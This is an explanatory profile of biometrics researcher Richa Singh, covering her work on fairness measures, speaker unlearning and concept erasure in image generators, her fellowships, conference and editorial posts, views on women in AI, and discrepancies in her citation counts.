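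Majumdar and colleagues also proposed a new measure of fairness, meant to avoid giving a good score to a program that is fair but useless. But their formula simplifies to the difference in accuracy between two groups, so a program that was equally bad for both would still get a perfect score.

Predicting whether someone is wearing a necktie is a different task from recognising them, so the experiments don't show whether the method would reduce false matches in face recognition or reduce the regional differences that Facebook paid the group to study.

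### Erasing a voice

Singh argued in the ACM interview that deleting a person's record is not enough once a model has trained on it. The model's weights may still hold information from that person's face or voice. Retraining without that person's data would solve the problem but can be very expensive, so researchers are working on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from the start.

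Pathak, Shreshtha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Inspired Audio Unlearning*, put the idea to its most direct test in her recent work. Singh and Vatsa are the other two authors. The models in the study listen to a recording and choose the speaker from a fixed list. To remove one woman from the list, for example, the method works as follows:

1. It reverses and shrinks the weights that the network's last layer uses to recognise her, so that evidence for her becomes evidence against her.
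2. It relabels her recordings as equally likely to belong to anybody on the list.
3. It trains the network further, to keep naming the other speakers correctly while becoming as uncertain as possible about her.
4. It mixes some of her last-layer weights into everyone else's, and some of theirs into hers, to blur whatever is left.

The quantum physics is only an analogy. The published formula for step 3 also appears to contain a misprint, since as written it would reward certainty about her, though the derivative that follows has the right sign.

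On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, one network's accuracy on the chosen speaker fell from 100% to 0%, while its accuracy on everyone else fell only from 98.51% to 97.03%. An older technique, gradient ascent, also erased the speaker but left accuracy on the others at only 35.45%. Two more techniques preserved accuracy on the others but did not erase the speaker at all.

The method did much less well with repeated removal requests, which any large service would have to expect. When the team removed six of 60 speakers one after another from a different collection, accuracy on the remaining speakers fell from 96.33% to 64.74%. Pathak and colleagues called the result robust, and it was far better than the alternatives, but few operators of a voice login could accept that accuracy.

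An accuracy of 0% shows only that the network no longer gives the right name. Traces of the voice could survive in its inner layers, and the researchers did not try to recover them or compare the network with one that had never been trained on the speaker. The method also needs the person's recordings to erase the voice, so an operator would have to keep them until the erasure was finished.

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025), again with Singh as last author, addresses a related problem in image generators. A generator that unlearns one breed of dog often loses similar breeds too. The paper's method, FADE, finds the concepts closest to the unwanted one and penalises changes to them during erasure. After FADE removed the Welsh springer spaniel, a classifier still recognised 92.6% of the pictures of similar breeds,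 compared with 2.4% for a rival method, Receler.

Classifiers gave FADE about 95 to 99 out of 100 on a combined score for erasing the target and keeping its neighbours, but 40 human volunteers gave it 59.49. The volunteers still rated it above the competing methods. The experiments covered dogs, birds, flowers, everyday objects and nudity, and none tried to erase an individual's face.

### Fusion, audits and consent

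Singh named the move from hand-written rules to learned ones as the most important step in biometric fusion. An engineer might once have written a rule that gave more weight to a fingerprint than to a face in poor light. A newer system learns from data how much weight to give each trait, and can rely more on the area around the eyes when a mask covers the rest of the face. Singh had already used learning in this way in her dissertation to combine regions of a face.

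She warned that fused systems still need checks for robustness and fairness. *ILLUSION* reports one deepfake detection test that combined separate detectors for sound and pictures. The combination correctly labelled only 20.8% of the videos in which both were genuine.

Singh also expects biometric systems to become auditable, and thinks the field's success will depend partly on respect for consent. None of the experiments above tests auditability or respect for consent. *Trustworthy AI* had called for developers to disclose their training data and test conditions, which an auditor would need, and in 2024 she co-wrote an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on fairness, privacy and regulation in datasets. Consent is difficult for a field that gathers many of its faces from the internet. An ethics committee approved the creation of *ILLUSION*, and the team limits access to academic institutions,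 but the committee's approval is not consent from the 200 people whose faces and voices the researchers used.

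## What honours and leadership posts has she held?

Four professional bodies honoured Singh between 2018 and 2025. Three of them published their reasons, which follow the course of her research from face recognition to secure biometrics and then to responsible AI.

### Fellowships

The first honour came in 2018, when the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), an association of scientific and professional societies, made her a Fellow "for contributions to face recognition and pattern classification". IAPR chooses Fellows every second year and may choose no more than 0.25% of its membership. It named 20 that year at its conference in Beijing, according to the University of Toronto's *Professor Dickinson named Fellow of IAPR*. They included Arun Ross, her co-author on the mosaicing paper. Singh and Ujjwal Maulik were the only two from India.

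In its call for nominations for that round, IAPR (2017) described both scientific contributions and service to the association as essential.

Singh became a Fellow of IEEE, the international engineering society, in the class of 2021. The IEEE Computer Society cites her "contributions to robust and secure biometrics", which fits her group's work on spoofing and adversarial attacks. Each year, IEEE's board can confer the grade on at most one in a thousand of IEEE's voting members. According to IEEE (2021), 282 people received it that year.

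The Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE) elected her a Fellow from 1 November 2024. Caltech's *Ravi Ravichandran Elected as a Foreign Fellow to the Indian National Academy* (2024) describes it as India's only engineering academy, founded in 1987, and says it rewards outstanding contributions to engineering and technology. INAE's list of new Fellows (2024) gives no reasons for individual elections. Five of the nine new Fellows in computing headed companies or a company's Indian business, including Shantanu Narayen of Adobe, so research is not the only route to election. The list also gives Singh's title as head of department, so she still held that post in the autumn of 2024.

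ACM named her one of 56 new Distinguished Members in February 2025. ACM's *Renowned Computing Society Announces New Class of Distinguished Members* (2025) gives the reason as "contributions to responsible AI and facial recognition". Candidates must be nominated and have at least 15 years' professional experience and five years of professional membership in the past ten. Their peers choose among them based on their technical work and volunteer service, and ACM also expects them to have been mentors.

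Up to 10% of ACM's members can hold this grade, and ACM Fellows rank above it. It is less exclusive than the IEEE fellowship, although the two limits aren't directly comparable because ACM's covers everyone who holds the grade, while IEEE's covers only one year's new Fellows.

### Other academies and awards

IIT Jodhpur also describes Singh as a member of the "National Academy of AI (USA)". The University of Florida's *Celebrated researcher Juan Gilbert awarded NAAI membership* (2026) calls the academy an international scientific organisation that promotes AI, interdisciplinary research and academic collaboration. It is not one of the long-established US National Academies of sciences, engineering and medicine.

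It is hard to know how much weight this membership deserves. The academy's secretariat explained Gilbert's election partly by his "meaningful achievements and sustained contributions" to AI. USC Dornsife's *Daniel Lidar* quotes a similar reason, "outstanding academic contributions and pioneering research achievements", for one of the world's leading quantum computing researchers. Either phrase would suit almost any successful researcher, whereas IAPR and IEEE at least named a subject in their reasons.

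Singh may also be a fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, India (NASI). IIT Jodhpur's *Award grant archive* has "elected NASI Fellow" beside her name but gives no year. ACM's September 2025 biography of her omits the fellowship, so she may have been elected later.

Singh and Vatsa shared a 2023–24 AI Gamechangers award for their research on face recognition and deepfakes. It comes from Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, and rewards particular uses of AI rather than whole careers. NASSCOM's *AI Gamechangers* (2021) explains how the judging worked in the first edition:

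1. Organisers screened more than 300 entries for quality and originality.
2. They scored the remaining entries on how well each identified a problem, how inventive the solution was, and its impact and scale.
3. Finalists presented their work to one of six panels, each with three experts, who gave the same three criteria equal weight.

Fifty entries, about one in six, received recognition, and 9% of all entries came from academia. If the 2023–24 judges used similar criteria, they would have considered whether people were using the group's software, but Nasscom may have changed the rules by then.

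Her earlier honours include the FAST Award from India's Department of Science and Technology. The Facebook award that ACM and IIT Jodhpur list among her honours is the research grant for her project on regional bias.

### Running conferences

Computer vision researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. Whoever runs the review therefore has some influence over what other researchers read.

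Programme chairs run that process. They set the rules for reviewers and recruit area chairs, senior researchers who each look after a batch of papers. They also settle disputes, approve the final list of accepted papers and decide which authors will give talks. A general chair runs the whole event, including the venue, the budget and the choice of other chairs, but normally leaves decisions on papers to the programme chairs. The division of work varies somewhat between conferences.

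Singh has done both jobs. Her home page at IIT Jodhpur lists these posts:

- **2016:** programme co-chair of BTAS, a conference on biometrics
- **2017:** general co-chair of ISBA, on identity, security and behaviour analysis
- **2019:** programme co-chair of FG, on face and gesture recognition
- **2020:** programme co-chair of IJCB, the International Joint Conference on Biometrics
- **2021:** general chair of FG
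- **2022:** programme chair of ICMI, on multimodal interaction, and of CVPR, on computer vision and pattern recognition

CVPR is by far the largest of these and reaches well beyond biometrics, covering subjects such as self-driving cars, medical scans and image generation. The 2022 conference received more than 8,000 submissions, far too many for any programme chair to read more than a tiny share, and accepted about a quarter of them. Chairs influence the conference mostly by choosing the area chairs and setting rules, for example on conflicts of interest or on what happens when reviewers disagree. Singh was one of several programme chairs that year, so we can't credit her alone with any particular decision.

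According to IIT Jodhpur, she was the first researcher from India to hold the post in the conference's 40-year history. The institute presumably means a researcher working in India, since many computer scientists who grew up there have made their careers in the United States.

IAPR requires service for its fellowship and ACM takes it into account, so her fellowships and committee work are not independent evidence about her research. Her BTAS and ISBA posts came before the 2018 IAPR fellowship, and her CVPR post came before the ACM grade.

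### Editorial work

Singh is an associate editor-in-chief of *Pattern Recognition*, a long-running journal in her field. Someone in this post helps the editor-in-chief run the journal, usually by rejecting unsuitable submissions, sending the rest to associate editors who find reviewers, and making or advising on the final decision. According to Synapse's *Richa Singh Singh*, she was on the editorial board of *Information Fusion* while still an associate professor in Delhi.

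In about 2021, she was also vice president for publications of the IEEE Biometrics Council, which brings together the IEEE societies with an interest in biometrics. Her term has probably ended, since a later biography on Underline, a site that hosts recorded conference talks, lists the post among those she "has also held", and neither ACM nor IIT Jodhpur mentions it in its more recent account of her work.

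In September 2025, the date of the ACM interview, Singh was associate editor-in-chief of *Pattern Recognition* and founding co-editor-in-chief of *ACM AI Letters*. IIT Jodhpur's undated profile also lists both posts in the present tense. She probably still held them in late 2026, but editorial terms end, and the interview is the latest dated evidence for either post.

As a founding editor of *ACM AI Letters*, Singh has had more freedom to shape a publication than in her other posts, because founding editors help decide what a journal is for. She told ACM that the journal fills a gap between conferences and traditional journals. It quickly publishes peer-reviewed work that the community needs now, so authors don't have to wait months for review. Its subjects include theory, algorithms, practical applications, ethics and policy.

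FG 2021, the conference she chaired, had a journal section for its best papers. *Best Paper Section IEEE International Conference on Automatic Face and Gesture Recognition* (Jack, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the section in July 2023, at least a year and a half after the conference. Singh and Vatsa were two of its seven authors. The delay did little harm because researchers had already presented their work at the conference. It would matter more for a paper on a new deepfake detector, because newer generators could soon make the detector out of date.

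AI conferences already review papers within a few months, but authors have to meet a fixed deadline and usually get one short chance to answer the reviewers. A fast journal can take papers all year and let authors make corrections. But it is hard to find reviewers who will work quickly and still check the experiments properly, and Singh did not explain in the interview how the journal would do this. ACM publishes both the journal and the interview, so it had an obvious interest in letting her make the case for the journal. Figures for the time from submission to decision, and for later corrections, would be better evidence of whether the journal works.

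### Women's careers in AI

ACM also asked Singh about women in AI, particularly in India and the Global South, and she was optimistic. She said that the number of trained people in India is growing and that many institutions are young enough to build an inclusive culture from the start. She has first-hand experience of young institutions, since IIIT-Delhi and IIT Jodhpur both opened in 2008.

She pointed to women who lead research on languages with little digital text, and on AI for public health, farming and access to financial services. In her view, they are widening the range of problems the field values. This implies that who does the research affects which problems get studied, which is a stronger claim than that existing research programmes should include more women. She also wants women to help decide what generative AI systems can do and what limits they have.

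She named three obstacles: women leaving research in mid-career, too little support for people caring for families, and the difficulty of moving for work. She proposed visible role models, organised mentoring, flexible rules within research groups, and assessments that allow for career breaks. She gave no figures for how many women leave or how well these remedies work.

Mentoring is the remedy closest to her own work. Besides her doctoral students, she has guided more than 200 bachelor's and master's students, according to IIT Jodhpur. The institute doesn't report how many of them were women.

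### Counting citations

Her point about career breaks applies to citation counts, which are not adjusted for them. IIT Jodhpur credits Singh with more than 400 publications, over 16,200 citations and an h-index of 71, meaning that 71 of her papers have at least 71 citations each. The institute gives no date or source for these numbers.

Rankless, a website that uses the open database OpenAlex, has a much lower total of about 4,300 citations for 218 papers. That is roughly half as many papers as the institute counts, and half as many citations per paper. Part of the reason is that Rankless ignores citations from papers that have never been cited themselves. Its page is undated, so the two totals may also come from different years.

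IIT Jodhpur's research portal, which is separate from her profile, lists 390 publications under Richa Singh, but some are almost certainly by other people with the same name. Of 20 entries from 2014 and 2015, one is about wind speeds and farming, one about treating water in wetlands and one about robot arms. If the same share held throughout, nearly 60 of the 390 would be by somebody else, though the share may be higher or lower in other years.

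The bibliography dblp separates her from her namesakes more carefully, under the label "Richa Singh 0001". It listed 401 records as of October 2024, which is the safest dated figure for her output. The portal's total is lower even though it includes other people's papers, so the portal probably lacks some of hers. The dblp figure counts only publications, so it can't show which citation total is right.

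Even an accurate citation total would need careful interpretation. Rathgeb and colleagues cited the plastic surgery database partly to explain its faults, and a critical citation adds as much to her count as a favourable one. Her group's papers also cite one another, as is normal when researchers build on earlier work. Almost every citation of her work is also a citation of Vatsa's.
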